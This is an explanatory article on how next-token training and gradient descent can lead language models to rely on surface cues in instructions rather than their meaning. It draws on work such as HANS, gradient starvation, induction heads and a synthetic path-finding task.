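# Shortcut learning in language models: how next-token training can pick up the wording of instructions instead of their meaning

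## What a shortcut is, and what next-token training asks of a model

Shortcut learning happens when a trained system gets its answers right by relying on an incidental feature of the data, then goes wrong when that feature no longer predicts the right answer. Researchers have described it in image classifiers, sentence classifiers, and the large language models behind chatbots. A language model may produce a fitting response to an instruction by relying on the instruction's meaning or on its wording, and on ordinary inputs the two are hard to tell apart. Whether the usual way of training these models encourages reliance on wording depends on what that training measures.

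### Predicting the next token

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to whole words, but the German word *Trägheit* ("inertia") takes three tokens. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The prompt is the text a user supplies, the instruction is the part of the prompt that tells the model what to do, and the response is the text the model adds.

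One token at a time sounds like a narrow way to produce a long answer, but probability theory puts no limit on it. Write $p$ for the prompt and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the tokens of the response. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_n \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

This identity holds for any distribution over text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor can therefore reproduce any distribution, including one of correct solutions to hard problems. So producing text one token at a time does not stop a model from following instructions, but the identity does not tell us whether training will find such a predictor.

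Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, written $\theta$) to lower a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, which in general compares two probability distributions. Only one term remains here, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) explain, because the "correct" distribution gives probability 1 to the word that came next and 0 to all the others.

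In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, a model gives these probabilities for the next word after "So long and thanks for": "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the training text continues with "all", the loss on that token is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continued with "that", the loss would be about 2.53. After "all", the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the loss is 0.26 if "the" comes next. The losses on "all" and "the" add up to 1.08, which is also −ln(0.44 × 0.77), the chain rule in logarithmic form.

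The loss for each token depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next token, not on how the model arrived at that probability. A model that had memorised the title of Douglas Adams's novel would get the same loss here as a model that had learned how English farewells generally go, provided both gave "all" a probability of 0.44.

In the example, the model made its second prediction with "all" in view because "all" was the word in the text, even though the model had given it less than even odds. Showing the model the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have produced itself, is called teacher forcing, and it matters a good deal later on. In use there is no correct text to show, so the model has to continue from its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing training from use because they go wrong in different ways. In use, small errors accumulate. With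 a 1% chance of error at each token, a 200-token response has a more than 86% chance of containing a mistake. The familiar complaint about accumulating errors assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, which Bachmann and Nagarajan dispute for certain tasks.

Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. At each position, the network computes a score for every token so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds together numerical representations of those tokens in proportion to their weights. It does this many times in parallel in each layer, and training shapes the parameters that produce the scores. Any earlier token can receive weight, whether it is the verb of the instruction, a comma, or the last word of a half-finished answer. The mechanism doesn't reserve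 weight for the tokens that carry the request, and training will tend to put weight on a comma if that lowers the loss.

### Instruction tuning and the loss mask

Models first go through pretraining on very large amounts of general text. Developers then continue with instruction tuning, that is, further training on instructions paired with good responses; Jurafsky and Martin speak of hundreds of thousands of examples. The loss stays the same except for one change, which *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a 2023 study of open instruction-tuning datasets, writes out as a factor on each term. In slightly different notation from that of *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), with $t_j$ for the tokens of prompt and response together,

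$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} m_j \log P_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}),$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to a response and 0 if it belongs to a prompt. This factor is the loss mask. The model still reads the masked tokens, and attention still draws on them, but they add nothing to the loss. The practice remains standard: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches it on the grounds that scoring the prompt wastes training signal and can make a model memorise prompts, though some researchers do score the instruction too.

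Because the mask leaves instruction tokens out of the loss, an instruction affects the parameters during instruction tuning only to the extent that it helps predict the response. Suppose every long passage in a dataset comes with the instruction "Summarise this" and a three-sentence summary. A model that ignored the verb and summarised every long passage in three sentences could reach the same loss as a model that used the verb. If some long passages came with "Translate this" and a translation instead, the verb would help predict the response.

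### What counts as a shortcut

The standard definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which is mostly about images. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures made the same way, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes are moved to other corners, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

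At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A test set drawn from the same distribution cannot distinguish them, since all three classify it correctly. Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort decision rules by how far they generalize. Some fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on those new examples too and fail only when the distribution changes, while the intended rule still works after the change. Which rule counts as intended depends on what people wanted, and nothing in the toy example's training pictures singles it out.

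Shortcut learning is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in front of German crowds in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. An expert commission examined him in 1904 and correctly found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. The questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans could not add, but he had learned to stop tapping when he saw this change.

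### An early case in language: word overlap

The best-known early example with text comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, pointed out that a classifier could get this right without working out who paid whom, by answering "follows" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. That rule would also answer "follows" if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong.

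McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect models to learn the rule. They trained their classifiers on MNLI, where 2,158 of the 392,702 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. The 261 were weak evidence against it, since 133 of them had a negation only in the premise, and a model could handle those by learning a second crude rule about negation. So they built a test set, HANS, in which rules of this sort fail on half the items. It covers plain word overlap and two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it.

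BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on the items where overlap gives the right answer. On the items where overlap misleads, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three versions of the rule, where chance is 50%. Three other classifiers mostly did worse. Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern, because crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI but were about equally accurate on both kinds of item, at 75% and 77%.

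BERT seems to have been able to represent who did what to whom, but its training data did little to make it use that ability. It had handled subjects and objects well in other tests, yet it scored 0% on HANS items that merely swapped them. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT's scores on HANS rose to 100%. The improvement was less consistent when they held some sentence types back. In one run, BERT replaced its old shortcut with a new one, rejecting every valid inference from a passive sentence, probably because the passives left in its training data were all examples of invalid inference.

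This is good evidence that a model can learn a distinction and still not apply it if its training data rarely require it. It is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because BERT was trained without a next-token loss or free-form instructions. Its pretraining consisted largely of filling in missing words using the text on both sides, and its fine-tuning taught it to choose among three labels.

Later reviews suggest that the problem persisted in models after BERT. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) mainly covers models with under a billion parameters. It lists reliance on particular words (such as treating negation as a sign of contradiction), overlap, the position of the answer and style, and reports that larger models were more robust. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews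 larger models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and concludes that scale does not eliminate the problem and sometimes worsens it. One explanation it offers is that larger models are better at picking up patterns in the examples, including misleading ones.

### A two-way test of whether a model uses content

For instructions, the intended rule is to respond to content, meaning what the instruction asks for. To test whether a model follows this rule, we can reword an instruction and check that the answer stays the same in substance. We can also change the instruction's meaning while keeping the wording close, and check that the answer changes to match.

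The instruction "Sort these names from youngest to oldest" can be reworded as "Put these people in order of age, starting with the youngest" without changing its meaning. "Sort these names from oldest to youngest" uses exactly the same words but has the opposite meaning. A model that relied on which words were present would probably treat the two "Sort these names" instructions alike and the rewording differently, which is the reverse of what the user wants.

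Neither half is enough alone. A model that gave the same answer to everything would pass the rewording half perfectly, and a model that changed its answer whenever a comma changed could seem to pass the other half unless someone checked that the new answers were correct. Geirhos and colleagues show both failures in image recognition, where networks separate some pairs of images that people put in the same category and group other pairs in which people see no resemblance.

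Models often choose tokens at random according to their predicted probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt may differ, and the effect of a rewording has to be compared with that variation. A model may also fail on an unusual phrasing because it is harder to parse, which is a weakness but not necessarily a shortcut. Passing such a test shows only that the model handles the variations tested.

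### Three kinds of shortcut, and how researchers look for them

People use "shortcut" for at least three different failures in instruction following, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A wording shortcut relies on a cue, which is a surface feature of the instruction that goes with the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. For example, a model might reply in French whenever the prompt mentions Paris, because mentions of Paris and French replies went together in its training data. This kind of shortcut is the most similar to the word-overlap rule, and the two-way test is designed to detect it.

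A visible-text shortcut uses other text in view that makes the target easy to predict, so the model never has to learn the intended computation. For example, a model can learn to continue a worked solution from the line above without learning how to choose the first line. Bachmann and Nagarajan use the term "Clever Hans cheat" for the version in which teacher forcing reveals earlier answer tokens that make later ones easy to predict. Such a shortcut can stay hidden as long as the tester supplies the correct earlier text, so a test for it has to make the model write the whole answer itself.

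A model has learned a format shortcut when it produces the form of a good answer whatever the instruction says. For example, it might answer a request for a single date with a polite numbered list of five tips. Such a model can easily pass the half of the test that rewords the instruction, but it fails when the meaning changes.

Researchers study visible-text shortcuts mainly through theory and synthetic tasks, which are small artificial problems for which the experimenter knows the right computation. To study how models learn form, researchers fine-tune them on data whose instructions they have altered or removed. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), for example, trains on responses alone. To study reliance on wording, they plant a misleading cue in the fine-tuning data, or they test finished models whose training data they do not control, as *Do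 LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) does. Work on shortcuts that arise in instruction tuning was still scarce when Song and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024.

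## Why the loss rewards the easiest cue in the visible text

Language models learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each parameter changes, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient has a simple form at the network's output, and this explains much of why a model can learn to rely on a cue instead of the content.

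### The error that drives learning

Before it produces probabilities, the network gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_v$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If the token that actually comes next is $y$, the loss is $-\log P(y)$, which equals $-z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating with respect to one logit gives

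$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. So the gradient on a logit is the predicted probability minus the target. In the earlier example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 when "all" came next, so the gradient on that logit is −0.56 and a step of descent raises it. The gradient on "the" is +0.33, and a step lowers it.

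The chain rule of calculus carries these errors back to the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_v \left(P(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y]\right) \nabla_\theta z_v.$$

Every update therefore scales with the error. Once the model gives "all" a probability of 0.99, the error on it is −0.01, so this training example barely changes the model any further. Even a feature that would be a better basis for predicting the token gets only a tiny update.

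### A cue and a content feature that always agree

Two features are enough to show what follows. Let the content $c$ and the cue $s$ each be +1 or −1, and suppose they always agree in training. The right reply is "yes" when $c = +1$ and "no" when $c = -1$. The cue reaches the model as an input three times larger than the content, as might happen if the cue is a single conspicuous word and the content depends on how several words fit together. The logit for "yes" against "no" is

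$$z = w_c\,c + w_s\,(3s),$$

and both weights start at zero.

On every training example, the error has the same size, $e = 1/(1 + e^{|z|})$. Gradient descent raises $w_c$ in proportion to $e$ and $w_s$ in proportion to $3e$, since the cue's input is three times larger. The two weights therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 3. If $w_c = k$, the content contributes $k$ to the size of the logit and the cue contributes $3 \times 3k = 9k$. The cue contributes nine times as much because its larger input both speeds up the learning of its weight and multiplies that weight in the logit.

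| $k$ | From the content | From the cue | Error in training | Probability of the content's answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

At $k = 0.5$ the error has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, so the model scores very well on any test from the same distribution. But if the cue and the content conflict, the logit favors the cue's answer by $9k - k = 8k = 4$, and the model gives the content's answer a probability of about 2%.

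More training would not fix this. If we treat descent as continuous, going from $k = 0$ to $k = 1$ takes about 145 times as long as going from 0 to 0.5, because the error is so small by then, and at $k = 1$ the cue outweighs the content by 8 instead of 4. Removing the cue from the inputs makes a much bigger difference. A model with only the content would reach a content weight of about 2.6 in the time the model with both features takes to reach 0.5.

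### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect. It argued that features that occur in most examples take up the gradient, so the network learns rarer ones more slowly. In one experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs by an artificial difference in brightness and failed to learn the whiskers and edges that were still in the pictures.

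Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the general result for cross-entropy loss. They treat a very wide network as approximately linear in its parameters and split its training data into independent directions, which they call features. Feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it, roughly how much that feature contributes to correct classifications. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

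$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making feature $i$ stronger leaves the network responding less to feature $j$. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when there are two classes and the two features are slightly coupled, meaning that both bear on the same examples. (In the example above, the cue and the content coincide completely, so this definition would count them as a single feature. The theorem covers the less extreme case.)

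Pezeshki and colleagues ran their experiments on ordinary networks, which do not meet the theorem's assumptions. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify photographs of celebrities by hair colour, blond or dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. The network was 94.6% accurate overall but only 40.4% accurate on blond men, apparently because it used gender as a cue. They then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits, which keeps a strong feature from driving the error to zero on its own. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell by three points. Both runs used the same data, so the training set already contained the information needed to classify blond men.

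Another of their experiments is less clearly a failure of learning. The network had to classify handwritten digits as low or high, and the experimenters coloured them so that colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time. They had also flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape alone could predict the label at most 75% of the time. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test set where the colours were mostly reversed. But colour was the better predictor in training, so even an ideal predictor of those labels would have used it.

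Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment that fits language models well. A network is trained on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can reach zero loss on the book by learning either chess or how to read the arrows. In their view, learning to read the arrows is harmful only because it leaves no error from which the network could learn chess. They add that this starvation can help when the dominant feature generalizes, because the network then doesn't fit weaker features that may be noise.

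### When the instruction already accounts for the response

Like an incidental word, an instruction can become the easy cue if it stays in the context while the model trains on responses that the instruction already leads it to give.

Suppose a developer gives a model an instruction $i$ and some other text $x$, samples responses $r$ from the model, and trains the model on them with the instruction still visible. The expected gradient of the log probability is

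$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid i,x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(r \mid i,x)\right] = \sum_r \nabla_\theta P_\theta(r \mid i,x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first step uses $P \times \nabla \log P = \nabla P$, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 for any parameter values. On average, the model already predicts its own samples as well as any model could, so the average gradient from those samples is zero.

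With the instruction hidden during training, the cancellation no longer happens. For the first token of the response, the expected gradient on the logit of token $v$ becomes

$$P_\theta(v \mid x) - P_\theta(v \mid i,x),$$

which is the difference the instruction makes. Later tokens follow the same formula with the earlier part of the response added to both conditions.

Suppose a model replies formally with probability 0.95 when it sees an instruction to write formally and 0.30 when it doesn't, treating "formal or informal" as a single choice. We then train it on replies it sampled with the instruction visible. If the instruction stays visible during training, the 95% of samples that are formal each leave an error of 0.05 and the 5% that are informal each leave an error of −0.95, so the expected error is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0. If the instruction is hidden, the model predicts 0.30 but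 the samples average 0.95, so the expected error is 0.65. Training then pushes the model to reply formally without being asked, which is the idea behind context distillation.

The zero is an average over fresh, unselected samples. Individual samples still shift the parameters, and a developer who trains repeatedly on a small fixed set, or keeps only the best responses, will change the model. The result also doesn't hold exactly for responses written by people or by other models. If human writers reply formally 99% of the time under that instruction, the expected error is 0.04 with the instruction in view and 0.69 with it hidden, so there is still something to learn when the instruction is visible, but much less.

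A zero gradient also doesn't mean that the model has misread the instruction. The model may be responding to the content, to a cue in the wording, or to both, and this kind of training doesn't change its behavior. The result is therefore relevant to visible-text shortcuts, not to wording shortcuts.

### Induction heads and the low cost of copying

Some visible text is particularly easy to use because it repeats. Transformers develop induction heads that use this repetition. An attention head is one of the parallel units that carry out the weighted look-back over earlier tokens, and an induction head is an attention head that completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied these heads across 34 models.

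Completing a repeated pair of tokens, A then B, takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding B also encodes that A came before it. When A appears again, the second head attends to positions where the preceding token matches the current one, finds B, and raises B's logit. This works for any A and B, including random tokens, because it doesn't require having seen the pair in training. Suppose a user asks for a letter to Ms Okonkwo about a broken lift. When the response reaches "Ms", this circuit can supply the name without any representation of what the letter is for.

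Copying the name is correct, as most copying is. It matters here because it is easy and ordinary text often rewards it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model could get 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion training tokens (31.7%) right by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the context.

Şahin and colleagues then trained two one-billion-parameter models, one normally and one with those tokens left out of the loss. At the end of training, the second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. In a shorter comparison, leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so it mattered which tokens were left out, not how many.

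They also tested both models on 34 tasks where the model must infer a rule from five examples and produce a new answer, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". The normal model averaged 20.6% and the other model 19.5%. In some of these tasks, the right answer also appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the normal model's average fell to 15.1% and the other model's rose to 22.1%, so part of the normal model's original score had come from copying answers from the examples.

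The two models began to solve these tasks at about the same point in training, so the 22.1% does not prove that copying had held back the learning of rules. The second model had also become less likely to repeat text, which would help it on a test where the answer never appears in the prompt. The result still shows that a model can learn to infer rules from examples with far less copying than usual, which counts against the broader hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for most learning from context.

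Their own evidence for that hypothesis was strong for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large ones. Later work both supports and challenges the hypothesis. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that disabling the 1% or 3% of heads that matched repeated text most strongly made larger, widely used models worse at tasks with examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that a different type of head, which carries a compact representation of the task, matters more. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models studied, but removing the strongest one had mixed effects. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did at least as much damage.

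### Common continuations come first

Feed-forward layers, the other main component of a transformer, process each position separately. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) found in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* that the two components tend to learn different kinds of prediction, and at different times during training.

After "John gave a book to", a model can predict "the" because "to the" is common in English. It can also predict "Mary" if Mary is in the story. Chen and colleagues call the first a distributional association and the second in-context reasoning. They built a small task with the same structure, in which each sequence contains a trigger token. Half the time, the trigger is followed by a generic token that is the same in all sequences, and otherwise by a token specific to that sequence. A two-layer transformer learned the generic token within a few steps and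 the sequence-specific one later. It stored the generic answer almost entirely in its second feed-forward layer. When Chen and colleagues removed that layer from the trained model, it gave the sequence-specific token a probability of about 0.98.

The proposed explanation for this order is noise in the gradient. In a simplified one-layer model, the feed-forward layer can learn the generic association in its first step from a handful of examples, whereas the attention layer needs a number of examples proportional to the vocabulary size. The same order appeared in Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. On sentences like the one about Mary, it predicted "the" from about step 10 and began to favour the right name only after step 2,000.

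Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, extended this from the first step to the end of training. They proved that a one-layer transformer can reach the lowest possible loss on a task of this kind, and that a version of gradient descent reaches it quickly if the weights are restricted to a suitable form chosen in advance. In the trained model, the feed-forward layer predicts the generic token and attention predicts the one from the context. The correct rule is to repeat whatever followed the trigger, and the model does this even for output words that did not appear in training.

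They trained 13 variants on sequences where only 4 of the 60 vocabulary words were ever the answer. Four variants with unrestricted weights reached the lowest possible loss but failed on new answer words. Only the variants with fully restricted weights generalized. Although the architecture could represent the intended rule, ordinary gradient descent settled on a rule that worked for the four familiar words.

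These are small models on an artificial task, and a narrow rule can succeed more easily when there are only four answer words. Real text has far more names and objects to recall, which may be why the induction heads in real models copy arbitrary tokens. Still, the experiment shows that a model can reach the minimum of the loss without learning the rule that people had in mind.

### What log loss is minimised by

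The obvious reply to all this is that log loss does not favour shortcuts. Write $q$ for the true distribution of the next token in some context and $P$ for the model's. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_v q(v)\log P(v) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P),$$

where $H(q)$ is the unavoidable uncertainty in the text and the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $P = q$. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The best possible predictor gives each token its true probability in each context. If the content of an instruction affects which response follows, that predictor uses the content, and any model that ignores it pays for doing so.

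Using the content instead of the cue lowers the loss by an amount that depends on how often the two disagree. Suppose they agree in 90% of examples and the reply always follows the content. A model that uses only the cue does best by giving the cue's answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.325. A model that uses the content can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero. At 99% agreement, the cue-only model's loss falls to 0.056. At 100%, the difference disappears, and log loss doesn't favor either the content or the cue.

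Counterexamples change how the model learns as well as what it ends up learning. If the cue in the two-feature model misleads in 10% of examples, the examples where cue and content agree push the cue's weight up, and those where they conflict push it down. Both kinds push the content's weight up. The cue still contributes more to the logit early in training, but its contribution can never exceed 2.2 and eventually settles near 1.1. The content's contribution keeps growing past it, so the model eventually follows the content whenever the two conflict.

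I think the most important argument against blaming the objective is that pretraining text contains examples where word order matters. People write about sorting both from youngest to oldest and from oldest to youngest, and the text that follows usually matches the order they describe. A model that ignored the order of those words would mispredict often enough to raise its loss.

The argument above describes the best predictor, but training may find a different one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tested almost the same example. A stable feature completely determined the label, a cue ten times larger agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 inputs were random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a loss around one billionth, but scored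 below 40% on a test set where the cue was wrong 90% of the time.

The model used the cue for the 90% of examples where it worked, and the noise let it fit the hundred or so exceptions one by one through accidental patterns. The exceptions then no longer produced any error, so training stopped pushing the model towards the stable feature. Puli and colleagues trace this to a known property of gradient descent on log loss. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent moves towards the solution with the largest margin for a given size of weights, where the margin is how far an example's logit falls on the correct side of the decision boundary. A large cue plus a little memorised noise achieves that margin with smaller weights than the stable feature would need.

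They also proved that a linear model with equal margins on all the training examples would use only the stable feature in this setting, provided it has fewer input features than examples. Losses that discourage overly large margins reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks. So log loss has the right minimum here, but minimizing it with gradient descent leads to a model that relies on the shortcut.

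How far this carries over to language models depends on how easily they can memorise exceptions. Pretraining usually goes over most of its text only once or a few times, which gives the model less opportunity to memorise them. Instruction tuning uses much smaller datasets, often more than once, so it seems closer to Puli and colleagues' setting.

The other limit on the reply is that the true distribution may itself depend on a cue. If the people who wrote a dataset gave longer answers to polite requests, the best predictor of their answers will use politeness. The coloured digits were another example. Log loss then pushes a model to learn that dependence, and a developer who doesn't want it has to change the data.

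### Features of no use for the next token

Trained models contain many features that aren't needed to predict the very next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain where these features come from in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. The features contradict a stronger version of the complaint about next-token training, that it rewards a model only for representing what the very next token requires. If that were true, training would not reward a model for working out what an instruction means while reading it, since the next word of the instruction is usually predictable from grammar and topic.

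The gradient that shapes the model's internal state at a given position can be split into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token from that position. The second part, pre-caching, comes from predicting later tokens. Later positions can attend to this one, so their errors flow back through attention and train it to store information useful for those predictions. The third part, circuit sharing, arises because the same parameters operate at every position, so a feature that helps at one position also gets computed at others where it is useless.

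To test whether these extra parts matter, researchers trained small models on children's stories and blocked gradients between positions. The loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. Simple grammatical features were almost unaffected, so mainly other kinds of information depended on pre-caching. In an artificial task that requires a circuit like an induction head, models without pre-caching failed completely. An earlier forum post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, made the same theoretical point about gradients and attention. It also reported from informal experiments that blocking gradients did more harm in larger models, but gave no figures.

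Rofin and colleagues also studied a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The direct part of the gradient contributed nothing measurable to the model's representation of those squares, but the other two parts did. The model still represented these squares, but less accurately than the ones that affected the next legal moves.

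A loss mask removes the direct part of the gradient at every instruction position except the last one before the response. Rofin and colleagues show that the other two parts can still build real features, so masking alone doesn't stop the model from learning to read instructions. But those parts depend on the prediction errors on the response tokens. If a cue already makes these tokens easy to predict, the errors are small, and training does little to improve how the model reads the instruction.

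### Dividing the blame

The data are responsible for the shortcut when a cue and the content always agree. A loss that depends only on predictions cannot distinguish two rules that make identical predictions. This includes the losses of Puli and colleagues, since every example in the first two-feature model already has the same margin. The data are also responsible when a cue carries information of its own, as colour did for the digits.

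When two rules fit equally well, the optimiser and the way the network represents its inputs determine which one the model learns. The two-feature model favoured the cue only because the cue's input was larger. With equal inputs, gradient descent divides the logit evenly between the two features. The optimiser has more influence when the model memorises counterexamples, or when it reaches the lowest possible loss with a narrow rule, as Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's unrestricted models did.

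The next-token objective is therefore partly to blame for shortcut learning, but less than its critics often claim. Log loss provides no further training signal once the predicted probability is right, whatever the model based it on, and with gradient descent it can keep favouring a large cue over a weaker feature that predicts perfectly. Both problems also occur outside next-token prediction; the hair-colour classifier had the first, and Puli and colleagues' linear model had both. Next-token training adds to them through the amount of text the model can see when it makes each prediction. That text can include an instruction that already accounts for the response, and under teacher forcing it always includes the correct beginning of the answer, which causes the trouble in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task.

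## Synthetic tasks in which models ignore the goal in the prompt

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task in which the prompt describes a graph of numbered nodes joined by edges and names a start node and a goal node. The response is the path from start to goal. The task is built so that a model can predict most of the path without using the goal, if it can see the earlier steps. Their models learned to do this almost perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the first step more or less at random.

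### A two-armed graph by hand

Each graph is a star, with arms of equal length leading out from the start node. The goal is the node at the end of one arm. The prompt lists the edges in random order, each written with the node nearer the start first, and then gives the start and the goal.

A graph might have two arms, 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 12 → 5 → 8. The prompt might list its edges as 5–8, 7–3, 9–4, 7–12, 3–9 and 12–5, followed by the start node, 7, and the goal node, 4. The correct response is 7, 3, 9, 4. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct earlier nodes each time it predicts the next one.

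| Node to predict | Answer so far | How to find the node |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | nothing | Copy the start from the prompt |
| 3 | 7 | Two edges leave 7, and only the goal decides between them |
| 9 | 7, 3 | Look up the one edge that begins with 3 |
| 4 | 7, 3, 9 | Look up the one edge that begins with 9 |

If the goal were 8, the model would need to predict 12 in the second row, and could then look up 5 and 8 the same way. The Clever Hans cheat in this task is to look up the edge that begins with the previous node, which requires little more than an induction head.

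The lookup gives the right node every time in training, and an ideal predictor could use it too. But a model that uses it needs the goal to predict only one node, the choice between 3 and 12. If the model ignored the goal and gave 3 and 12 equal probability, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69, on that node and almost zero on the rest. With two arms of 20 nodes each, counting the start, it would predict 97.5% of the nodes correctly under teacher forcing, but it would reach the goal only half the time when writing the whole path by itself.

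Working backwards from the goal leads to the first node without any need to compare the arms. Exactly one edge ends in 4, and it comes from 9. Only one edge ends in 9, and it comes from 3, which is next to the start. There is only one edge to follow at each step, but a model has to take all these steps internally before it writes the first node.

### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two models from random parameters, GPT-Mini (a 12-layer transformer) and Mamba (a recurrent network). They also trained GPT-2 large, a 36-layer transformer already pretrained on text. For each shape of graph, they used 200,000 examples, with node labels drawn from 100 possible values, and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. They trained the models until they reproduced the training paths perfectly, except on graphs with 20 arms, which were hard to fit. GPT-Mini and Mamba made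 up to 500 passes over the data, in case they began to generalize late.

On new graphs, all three reached the goal about as often as a random choice of arm would. These are the results for GPT-2 large, in percent:

| Arms, and nodes per arm | Random choice | Normal training | Follows a supplied first node | Reversed path | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
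| 2 arms of 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms of 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms of 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The models were perfect on the training graphs and near chance on new ones, so they must have memorised which first node went with each training graph. Puli and colleagues' linear model similarly fitted its exceptions one by one.

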